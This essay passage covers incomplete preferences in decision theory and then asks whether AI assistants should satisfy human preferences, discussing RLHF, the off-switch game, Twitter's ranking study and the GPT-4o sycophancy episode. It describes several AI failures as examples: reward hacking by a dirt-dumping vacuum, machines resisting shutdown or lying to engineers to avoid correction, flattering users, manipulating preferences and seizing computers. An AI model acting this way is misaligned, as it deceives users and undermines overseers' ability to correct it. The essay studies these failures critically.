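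Finnis also directs the argument at expected utility theory, but it fails there. The theory requires only rankings, and Finnis accepts that people set priorities among the basic goods when they commit themselves to a way of life. A scholar, for example, reasonably gives more time to knowledge than to play. If her commitments are definite enough for her to rank her options, a decision theorist can represent her ranking like any other.

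### Trading friendship for money

Decision theorists point out that people often trade such goods against each other. Ana gives up evenings with friends to practise, and she has missed concerts for better-paid studio work. Raz held that refusing to compare friendship with money is part of being a friend. Chang replies that someone who would never sell a friend might gladly pay to have one. If friendship and money were incomparable, that person should refuse to pay as well, so they seem to rank friendship far above money.

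Chang's reply works well for goods far apart in importance. We learn less from choices between closer options, because Ana has to do something on Tuesday evening whether or not she has ranked them. If she practises, we can't infer that she preferred to. We would have to know whether a slightly better dinner invitation would have changed her mind, and observers rarely find out. Trade-offs therefore show that people can choose between very different goods, but not that they have a complete ranking.

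### Swaps that lose the pay rise

A decision theorist can also argue that gaps in a person's preferences can lose her money. Suppose Ana has the quartet with the $1,000 rise. Someone offers her a career in medicine in exchange, and since she prefers neither, she may accept. She is then offered the quartet without the rise, and since she again prefers neither, she may accept that too. Her preferences allowed both swaps, and she has lost $1,000 a year. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, credits the idea to Chang.

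In the earlier money pump, Ana's circular preferences led her to pay for a cello she already owned. Here nothing forces her to accept either swap, so she might instead keep the rise or stay in medicine. Gustafsson therefore devised a sequence of offers meant to rule out such alternatives. Ana starts with the quartet and a $2,000 rise, and receives up to four offers. The sequence ends if she accepts one, and if she refuses all four, she keeps what she has.

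| Offer | What she gets by accepting | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| First | quartet with a $1,000 rise | accept |
| Second | quartet with no rise | either |
| Third | medicine with a small grant | accept |
| Fourth | medicine with no grant | either |

Ana works backwards from the end. At the fourth offer she would choose between medicine with no grant and the quartet with the full rise. She doesn't rank these, so she might choose either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks losing the grant, and can't lead to anything she prefers to medicine with the grant. If she is cautious, she will accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the quartet with no rise and medicine with the grant, and again she might choose either. So refusing the first offer risks losing the whole rise, and can't lead to anything she prefers to a $1,000 rise. She therefore accepts the first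 offer, although by refusing all four she would have kept $2,000.

Thornley, writing about artificial agents, answers with a rule that an agent should never choose an option after turning down one it prefers. Once Ana has given up the quartet with the $1,000 rise for medicine, she may stay in medicine, but she may not return to the quartet without the rise. The rule also protects her in the case of the four offers. If she refused medicine with the grant, she would not later accept medicine without it, so she has no reason to settle early. Thornley shows that following the rule never requires her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can reason backwards from them. If she loses money because an offer surprises her, we can attribute the loss to her ignorance rather than to the gaps.

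Gustafsson objects that the rule takes sunk costs into account. When Ana chooses between medicine and the quartet without the rise, the rise is gone whatever she does, so it shouldn't affect her choice. This objection would be serious if the rule made her take something she liked less, as people do when they sit through a dull film because they paid for the ticket. But Thornley's rule only decides between options when Ana prefers neither, and she loses nothing by deciding such cases based on what she turned down.

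A further worry is that someone who follows such a rule will end up behaving as if she had a complete ranking. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, considers a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could equally have set off towards the water. Petersen proves that agents with gaps in their rankings can avoid such losses by choosing among whole plans and rejecting any plan that is worse than another available one. He also proves that some of the gaps always remain in some cases where the agent doesn't foresee its later options.

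### Utility without completeness

If gaps are not irrational, decision theorists need some way to represent them. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for people who can't compare every pair of options. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. One of the paper's theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) supplied extra conditions under which it holds. Later work represents such a person's preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one. The person likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) showed in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that the other standard axioms are enough for this kind of representation under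 fairly general conditions.

Two functions are enough for Ana's case:

| | Quartet | Quartet with $1,000 rise | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 60 | 61 | 50 |
| Second function | 40 | 41 | 50 |

Both functions rank the quartet with the rise above the quartet without it, so Ana prefers it. But they rank medicine and the quartet in opposite orders, with or without the rise. If a much larger rise took the quartet to 75 on the first function and 55 on the second, both would rank it above medicine, and Ana would prefer it. The theory also covers risk. An even chance of the quartet with that larger rise or of unemployment, which is at 0 on both functions, is worth 37.5 on the first and 27.5 on the second, so she would prefer medicine to the gamble.

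Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, raise a problem that no rule about swaps can solve, because it involves only one choice. Suppose a second cellist, Ben, has the same options as Ana, and that the two careers are incomparable for both of them. A coin toss will settle what they do:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Ana plays, Ben practises medicine | Ben plays, Ana practises medicine |
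| Gamble 2 | both play, with the rise | both practise medicine |

Gamble 2 is better for Ana, because it gives her the same chance of each career and adds a pay rise if she ends up playing. It is better for Ben for the same reason. Yet neither of its outcomes seems better than either outcome of Gamble 1, since each replaces one person's career with an incomparable one. If a gamble can be better only when some outcome of it is better, these judgments contradict each other. Tarsney and colleagues take this as an argument that the two careers were comparable all along.

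Another reply uses sets of functions. If we add Ana's and Ben's utilities, Gamble 1 is worth 110 on the first function and 90 on the second, while Gamble 2 is worth 111 and 91 on average. Gamble 2 is worth more on every function, even though the functions rank each pair of outcomes differently. So the principle that a better gamble must have a better outcome is false, and Tarsney and colleagues agree that believers in incomparability would do best to give it up.

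Giving it up has a drawback, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) illustrates with fruit. A shopper would like one more apple and one more orange. She could also gain four apples and lose two oranges, or gain four oranges and lose two apples, but she prefers neither trade to keeping the fruit she has. An even gamble between the two trades gives her, on average, one more of each fruit, so the theory implies that she should prefer the gamble to what she has. Yet whichever trade she gets, she won't prefer it to her present fruit. That is uncomfortable, though probably less so than telling Ana and Ben to refuse a gamble that improves both their prospects.

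### What is left to judgement

A decision theory with gaps can't require people to choose the best option, since there may not be one. It can require them not to choose an option if they prefer another that is available. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, defends a slightly stricter rule of this kind and denies that rationality requires completeness. The rule stops Ana from taking the quartet without the rise when she could have it with the rise, but it doesn't help her choose between the quartet and medicine. Gaps also affect Harsanyi's social calculation. If each person has a set of utilities, each society has a set of totals, and when these totals rank two societies differently, the theory leaves the societies unranked.

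Chang describes several ways people might deliberate about such choices. Ana can make the goods more specific by asking whether to play late Beethoven with these three people or treat patients in her own town. She can draw on what she has learned from doing similar things, or ask which choice suits her life so far. An Aristotelian would call skill in this kind of deliberation "practical wisdom". MacIntyre made a related point about the power company, whose managers had to use judgement before they had anything to calculate.

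But a gap in Ana's preferences doesn't show that there is a better choice for practical wisdom to find. If the two lives really are incomparable, a wise cellist has no more reason to choose one than a careless cellist has. If Ana can see through practical wisdom that medicine is better for her, the lives were comparable after all and lacked only a common unit. Aristotelians are therefore better off claiming that goods are incommensurable than that they are incomparable. David Wiggins describes the kind of incommensurability they need, in which two goods have no rate of exchange that holds in every situation. One can still matter more to a particular person, given her talents and promises.

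A decision theorist could record Ana's ranking once she had reached it, but couldn't have calculated it from her earlier preferences. Preference theorists can accept this too, and say that Ana formed a new preference by thinking it over. On their view, her thinking made medicine the better life for her, while Aristotelians hold that it was already better and her thinking allowed her to see this. The small-improvement argument is compatible with either account.

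## Should an artificial agent satisfy human preferences?

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant whether she should leave the quartet for medical school. The assistant could predict which life she would prefer and recommend it, or help her think about what is good in each. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, have mostly treated values as preferences. This approach is attractive partly because software companies don't have to decide what a good life is.

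### Russell's three principles

Engineers usually give a machine an objective and leave it to find the best means. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model and traces it to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Aristotle also thought that skill in finding means is worth little without a good end. Russell has a similar complaint, since he thinks people can rarely state their ends correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up. A more capable machine with a badly chosen goal would also have a reason to stop people from interfering, since it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off.

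Russell proposed a different design in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), based on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell thinks people, but not machines, are entitled to pursue their own objectives. A machine built on this view would help Ana play Beethoven and help Rawls's grass counter find a lawn, and its designers would not have to decide which of them was living better.

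*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns the idea into a game in which only the human knows what she wants, and the robot is scored on how well things go by her standard. A robot that watches Ana drink coffee should therefore learn to make coffee for her, not to want some itself. Ana may also act differently because the robot is watching, for example by making the coffee slowly so that it can see how she likes it.

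### When to ask first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why a machine that is uncertain about human preferences has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose Ana's assistant could accept a concert booking for her. Ana knows what the concert is worth to her, but the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that it is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because she has promised that evening to her sister.

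| What the assistant does | Expected value to Ana |
|---|---|
| Accepts the booking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes the booking and lets her stop it | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Asking is best because she will stop the assistant only when the booking would be bad for her. If she answers wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is still better than going ahead if she is wrong less than 40% of the time.

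Now suppose the assistant is certain that the concert is worth 10. Going ahead gives 10, while asking gives 10 × (1 − *e*), so asking is worse if there is any chance she makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a machine that was wrongly certain would treat adults the same way, which is a strong reason not to build a fixed theory of the good life into it.

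The argument supports uncertainty more than preferences. The 10 and the −10 could just as well measure how good the concert would be for Ana, whatever she prefers. An assistant unsure about that would have the same reason to ask her, if she were a good enough judge. An Aristotelian can therefore want a deferential machine too, and could have it treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people, as Hausman thinks economists should.

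### Learning from comparisons

Either kind of machine has to learn about people from what they do. The usual model assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer but make random mistakes. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the probability that someone chooses option *c* rises exponentially with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(βE[U(c)])

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose β is 1 and someone compares two chatbot answers, which have utilities of 1 and 0 for her. The exponentials are about 2.72 and 1, so she picks the better answer with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. If β were 0, she would pick at random, and if it were 5, she would pick the better answer about 99% of the time.

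Engineers use the model in reverse, inferring utilities from choices. If people choose one answer over another 90% of the time and β is 1, the first answer's utility must be about 2.2 higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare many pairs of answers. Engineers fit a "reward model" to these comparisons, then train the chatbot to write answers that score well on it.

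A gap of 1.1 with a β of 2 would also produce the 90%, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether people care a lot and choose carelessly, or care less and choose carefully. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. Random errors average out over thousands of comparisons, but if most raters in a hurry favour the more flattering answer, the model will treat flattery as something they value.

### Three explanations for every choice

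More observation won't solve this problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They split any explanation of behaviour into what a person wants and how she gets from her wants to her actions. Ana has three times sent a substitute to a concert and taken studio work, and there are at least three ways to explain it:

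- She preferred the studio work, and she chooses what she prefers.
- She preferred the concerts, and she always chooses what she likes least.
- She has no preferences at all, and this is simply how she behaves.

All three kinds of explanation can fit everything Ana ever does, even if an observer can already predict her every move. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Describing someone who wants the opposite of what Ana wants and always chooses badly takes hardly any more code than describing Ana. A realistic account, in which she mostly chooses well but panics when the rent is due, takes more code than the absurd ones.

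They conclude that a machine needs some assumptions about how people make mistakes, which it can't get from observation alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. The machine would then give more weight to choices people had thought about longer. This assumption should appeal to a preference theorist because it concerns how people think, not what is worth wanting.

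Satisfying human preferences may not be enough. Suppose Ana takes studio work and disappoints an audience by doing so. However long she thought about it, we would sooner believe that she did it to pay her rent than that she wanted to disappoint the audience. We seem to be relying on some idea of what people have reason to want, much as Anscombe did with the man who wanted a saucer of mud. A preference theorist could call this a generalisation about what people usually want. But anyone who learned that generalisation from people's behaviour, including what they say, would have had to interpret the behaviour first.

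### What Twitter showed its users

In early 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering for two minutes. In effect the company treated engagement as a revealed preference. Critics said this promoted angry posts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common reply that ranking algorithms mostly reflect what users have taught them.

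Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The table gives the difference that Twitter's ranking made, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

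| | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants more such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. But users barely preferred it overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed.

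Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what the person said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as before. When the researchers broke ties between tweets that a user had rated equally by favouring the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without favouring the reader's own side. Here the designers' judgement that hostility is bad counted only where users had expressed no preference.

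The study covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months, changing the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents.

A preference theorist can say that Twitter measured preferences badly, since someone who writes a furious reply hasn't shown that she wants to see more posts that make her furious. This answers the first result well, but it helps less with the re-ranked feed, where people asked to hear less from their opponents. They might change their minds if they were better informed, but the survey couldn't show whether they would, and a company would also find it hard to find out.

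### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

The problem was partly caused by how OpenAI had used people's preferences. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news report, OpenAI released it because users had rated it well in trials. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),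 the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

This looks like a conflict between momentary preferences and considered ones. People liked a warm answer when they saw one, but many complained once they noticed that every answer was warm. The preference theorist can fairly say that OpenAI should have given more weight to the complaints, which were preferences too. Nobody measured what users would have wanted on full reflection, so the case is only suggestive.

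An Aristotelian would explain the complaints the way Aristotle explained the love of honour. People want praise partly as a sign that their work is good, and praise from a machine that praises everything isn't such a sign. If Ana asks whether her recording is in tune and the assistant calls it stunning, she is pleased but learns nothing about her playing. The two accounts still disagree, for the reasons Aquinas gave, about a user who knows that the machine flatters everyone and wants the flattery anyway.

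### Making people easier to please

An artificial agent might also satisfy people's preferences by changing them. Suppose an assistant helps Ana find chamber music she will love, and succeeds half the time. If it could get her to love film scores instead, it might succeed 95% of the time. This would be an improvement if its instructions were to satisfy whatever preferences she ends up with. Russell thinks social media algorithms already do something similar by making users more predictable, so that their clicks are easier to guess. This is a plausible result of rewarding algorithms for clicks over long periods, but Milli and colleagues' study can't confirm it because it didn't follow people over time.

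If the assistant instead served the preferences Ana has now, it would have no reason to help her acquire new tastes unless she already wanted to. Under the same rule, MacIntyre's seven-year-old would still be playing chess only for candy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider adding up a person's preferences over her whole life, which raises the problem of how much weight each period should get. They also discuss machines that leave some outcomes unranked. Such a machine might have no preference between a world in which Ana asks for Bartók and one in which she asks for film scores. It would try to do well at whichever she asked for, but would have no reason to influence her choice. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

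A preference theorist can instead ask Ana how she wants her tastes to change. She may want to become a better listener but hate the idea of a machine managing her. This approach works well for adults who have thought about how they want to change, but not for the young chess player, or for someone like Vasanti, whose upbringing also shaped her views about which changes would be good. For them, designers need another way to distinguish education from manipulation, and the Aristotelian will say that education helps a person see what is good.

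### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think alignment researchers should stop treating preferences as the target. They use the term "preferentism" for the four theses they reject:

| Preferentist thesis | Main objections | What they propose instead |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise a utility function | People make systematic mistakes, and a ranking leaves out their reasons | Model people's limited thinking and the values behind their choices |
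| Rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility | Rational agents can have incomplete rankings, and the theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable | Build tools with limited aims, and systems that can reason about norms |
| An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences | Her preferences change, and may conflict from one situation to another | Follow the norms of a good assistant |
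| An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | People's preferences may not be comparable, and a central planner would have dangerous power | Follow standards that the people affected could agree on |

One of their best points is that people who compare a chatbot's answers usually say which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they want for themselves. So engineers are teaching the chatbot a standard for good answers, even if they describe this as learning human preferences. The method also fits Harsanyi's theory poorly. When engineers pool comparisons from many raters, the result is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. This rule ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another, which Harsanyi's sum depends on.

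If Ana asked a good assistant about medical school, it would find out what she cares about, tell her things she hadn't considered and leave the decision to her. If the two lives were hard to compare, it would not pretend to know which was better. It would let her values change without manipulating them. If she asked in a rage for help ruining the viola player's reputation, it might try to talk her out of it, and it could refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people an AI system affects to negotiate such norms, with different norms for different roles, as there are for drivers and doctors.

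This is close to MacIntyre's view that people learn what to aim at from the standards of shared activities, and it has a similar weakness. The role of a courtier also has norms, and flattery is among them. To say that a good assistant doesn't flatter, we need some idea of what assistance is for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this to agreement among the people affected. A preference theorist may answer that such agreement still rests on preferences, because people would choose the norms that give them more of what they want. That reply has some force, but people who negotiate a norm give each other reasons, which someone who merely reports a preference doesn't have to do.

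The evidence that alignment research relies on preferences is fairly good but not conclusive. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most of them never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The sample comes from papers that cite four well-known works, at least three of which are about training models on human comparisons, so it probably overstates how often the field uses preferences. The paper also raises the concern that researchers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, which leaves people fewer chances to contest the values a model learns.

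### Written values and thick values

The large AI companies also write down how their models should behave. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to flatter users, but the company released the flattering update two months later. Written guidance evidently doesn't guarantee much if the training rewards something else. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes. The constitution treats reliance on the model as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is an informed-preference test. It also appeals to accumulated human wisdom about what it is to be good for someone, and counts flattery as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful, which an Aristotelian would find more congenial.

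Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that documents of this kind are too loose, because they leave a language model to work out what words like "harmful" mean in each case. They also find serious weaknesses in preferences, because a preference ranking can't distinguish what someone values from an addiction, a passing fad or pressure from friends. They describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection turns into a measure of engagement, then a count of daily users, and finally quarterly revenue. At each step, the people in charge can meet their target while the user gets less of the connection she wanted.

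Edelman and colleagues reject the preference theorist's usual repair of correcting preferences for ignorance and bias. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice, and they say the theory of preferences can't settle either question. The dilemma about correcting preferences led to a similar conclusion, though Sobel showed that a preference theorist can at least explain why factual errors matter.

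Edelman and colleagues instead propose what they call thick models of value, which record why a person cares about something and how her values support each other. If Ana asked for help with her health, an assistant with such a model might find out that she wants enough energy to rehearse, not the longest possible life. They say that such models, like a grammar, would limit what can count as a value without favouring any particular values. This is hard to believe in difficult cases like the grass counter, who would say that he values counting. Somebody would have to decide whether that is a value or merely a taste. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

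### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer makes a more radical proposal, which would change how the machine itself reasons. In *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient that draws on MacIntyre, he argues that rational people don't direct their actions at goals, and that AI systems shouldn't either. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Grietzer thinks people act well by taking part in practices, which he sums up as "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician who cares about mathematics advances it by doing good mathematics, and doesn't bribe referees even if she is sure that her favourite theory deserves to win.

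Grietzer takes his main example from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. An elegant proof suggests new theorems and also improves people's sense of what is worth proving. This makes it artificial to ask whether the proof is valuable in itself or for what it leads to. Grietzer thinks kindness and honesty have the same structure, except that they apply to everything a person does.

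Grietzer turns this into a rule for choosing actions. The agent scores each action for how honest it is, up to some limit, and adds a score for how much honesty it will lead to later, up to a much lower limit. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3. An AI system could lie to its engineers to stop them from making it less honest. The lie might score 1 for honesty now and the full 3 for later, a total of 4. Telling the truth might score 9 now and 0 later, so the system tells the truth. A system that maximised its lifetime honesty would lie if it expected the lie to lead to enough honesty later. Grietzer's system would still accept a small loss of honesty now, say from 9 to 8, for a gain of 2 later.

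A machine with even an admirable goal may do terrible things to achieve it, and Grietzer's answer to this problem is ingenious. But he concedes that practices don't have clear boundaries. A mathematician who picks up a pen is still doing mathematics, but it is less clear whether an AI mathematician that seizes the world's computers is doing something else. Systems that support a practice raise the same worry. Grietzer imagines a marriage-therapist AI on Mars that looks after one couple beautifully and strips the Earth for computing power to do it better. His answer depends heavily on general virtues, such as kindness and respect, to rule this out.

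A commenter on the essay *Aligning to virtues* raises doubts about aligning machines to virtues. People agree about virtues more readily than about goals, but perhaps only because virtues are vaguer. A sense of duty might commit a machine to almost anything, and people have killed for honour. A reader of Grietzer's essay objected that it never explains what excellence would be for a machine, and that it imposes human standards on machines from outside. This objection seems less serious for mathematics, where a proof is valid whoever finds it, than for kindness, which people learn partly by being hurt and looked after.

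Cruelty is another problem for the theory because it might also pass the test of promoting itself. Cruel people often make others cruel, and they do it cruelly. Grietzer mentions that some forms of "anti-excellence" can spread in this way. To exclude them, he needs a reason to think that cruelty is bad, and the structure of a practice can't provide one. MacIntyre met the same difficulty with harmful practices and turned to an account of what human beings need to flourish. Grietzer also grants that an agent of this kind could still count as maximising expected utility, though with a strange-looking utility function, so decision theory doesn't rule it out.

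### One assistant and millions of users

People who don't think machines should aim to satisfy preferences often want them to look after users' real interests instead. Mill's argument against officials who do this is stronger against machines. A friend who wrongly thinks Ana should stay in the quartet may mislead one cellist, and her other friends may disagree with him. An assistant with the same mistaken opinion would give it to every musician who asked. If it swayed one in twenty of 10,000 musicians, 500 would make the same mistake. They might never find out, because the people they discussed it with would have had the same advice.

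A machine that serves preferences also poses this danger. Critics have asked Russell whether such machines would leave people helpless. He answers that people don't want to become helpless, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces and tell you to do it yourself, as parents do with a child. That may be right, but the machine would be refusing your request based on its estimate of what you wanted more deeply, and Berlin warned about rulers who reasoned that way.

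The safest course for an artificial assistant is usually to inform people and then do as they ask, within limits that protect others. The preference theorist can recommend this because better-informed preferences are the ones that count on that theory. An Aristotelian can recommend it because Ana won't get the good of music, or of medicine, from a choice that she doesn't understand and care about. If the assistant has good evidence that people who leave quartets for money tend to regret it, both think it should tell her. But if Ana has heard this and still prefers the insurance job, only the Aristotelian thinks that a good adviser might tell her she is making a mistake.

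MacIntyre would leave that conversation to "trusted but critical others", such as the three players who have worked with Ana for years. They have to live with the results of their advice, and she can tell them when they are wrong about her. An assistant does not play in the quartet, and its maker can change its character overnight for everyone who uses it, as OpenAI did twice in one week.
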